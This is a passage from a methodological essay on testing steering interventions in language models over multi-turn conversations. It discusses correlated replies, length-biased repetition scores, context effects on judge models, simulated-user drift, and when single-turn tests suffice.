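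Finally, the statistics should treat each conversation as one observation. Replies within a conversation resemble one another, and a model stuck in a loop at turn 15 will probably still be stuck at turn 16. If replies from the same conversation have a correlation of *r*, then *n* replies in conversations of *m* turns are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*)

independent replies. With 30 conversations of 20 turns and a correlation of 0.5, 600 replies are worth about 57. Treating them as independent would make the margin of error look less than a third of its true size. A simple solution is to calculate one number for each conversation, such as the rise in repetition from the first five turns to the last five, and compare those numbers.

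Even whole conversations may not be independent. The 30 conversations in the test by Xenos and colleagues used six opening prompts for each of five concepts. A bad vector for one concept would spoil all six of its conversations, so the results are weaker evidence about new concepts than 30 independent conversations would be.

### Errors from scores, judges and simulated users

If a repetition score rises with the length of the history, comparing with an unsteered conversation does not fully correct for this, because steering can also make replies longer and so give each new sentence more earlier text to match. Suppose any two sentences have a 0.2% chance of counting as a match. With ten-sentence replies, a sentence at turn 10 has 90 earlier sentences to match and a 16% chance of matching at least one. If steering lengthens replies to 25 sentences, those figures rise to 225 and 36%. The 20-point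 difference comes entirely from length. Comparing each sentence with a fixed number of earlier sentences, say 50 chosen at random, removes this error.

A judge model that reads the whole transcript can catch copying between replies, but the transcript may also change how it scores them. It might stop penalizing a stock phrase after 15 repetitions, or give a good reply a lower score because the previous ones were bad. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect in steering tests.

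Researchers could use planted replies to check whether a judge's ratings depend on a reply's position or the conversation before it, as well as on its quality. In their study of single replies, Xenos and colleagues screened human raters with a text that repeated one sentence three times, and excluded anyone who did not give it zero for fluency. A similar check for judges would place the same damaged reply at turn 2 of one transcript and turn 18 of another, then compare the scores.

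A coarse scale can also hide a gradual decline. The test by Xenos and colleagues counted a score of 1 out of 2 as fluent, so replies could slip from "almost perfect" to "noticeable errors" without changing the published percentage.

Simulated users can drift too, because they are also language models reading a growing conversation. The simulated student in the reminder tests by Leins and colleagues is one example. If a simulated user who should be distressed gradually calms down, the later turns become an easier test of compassion.

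Comparing steered and unsteered conversations with the same simulated user corrects for the user's own drift only if the user drifts equally in both. It may not, because it receives different replies in each. Researchers should therefore score the user's messages too, and repeat the test with simulated users based on different models, as Lu and colleagues did for persona drift.

### When a single turn is enough

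Single-turn tests are easy to reproduce because each prompt starts from the same conditions and no user's behavior affects the results. They also need much less computation than conversations. An earlier version of *SteeringSafety* used test sets with about 8,000 prompts and ran 25 combinations of method and target on each model. Replacing every prompt with a 20-turn conversation would require 20 times as many replies, and the model would have to process a long history for most of them.

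A single-turn test also measures most of the damage when the carry-over is low. If the carry-over is between 0 and 0.2, the plateau is at most 1.25 times the first-turn side effect. The ranking of two interventions can then reverse in later turns only if their first-turn side effects differ by less than 25%. A low carry-over is plausible when users ask unrelated questions, or when the software leaves earlier replies out of the input.

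A bad result on one turn is more conclusive than a good one. If the carry-over is not negative and each later turn adds at least as much as the first, the side effect will stay at or above its first-turn size while the intervention is on. Engineers can therefore use single-turn tests to reject interventions that already do too much damage. For the rest, they can run a few ten-turn conversations, switch the intervention off after turn 5 and see how quickly the deviation fades. If a fifth or less remains after one turn, a longer test is unlikely to change the ranking much. If almost all of it remains, the test should last as long as the conversations users will have.
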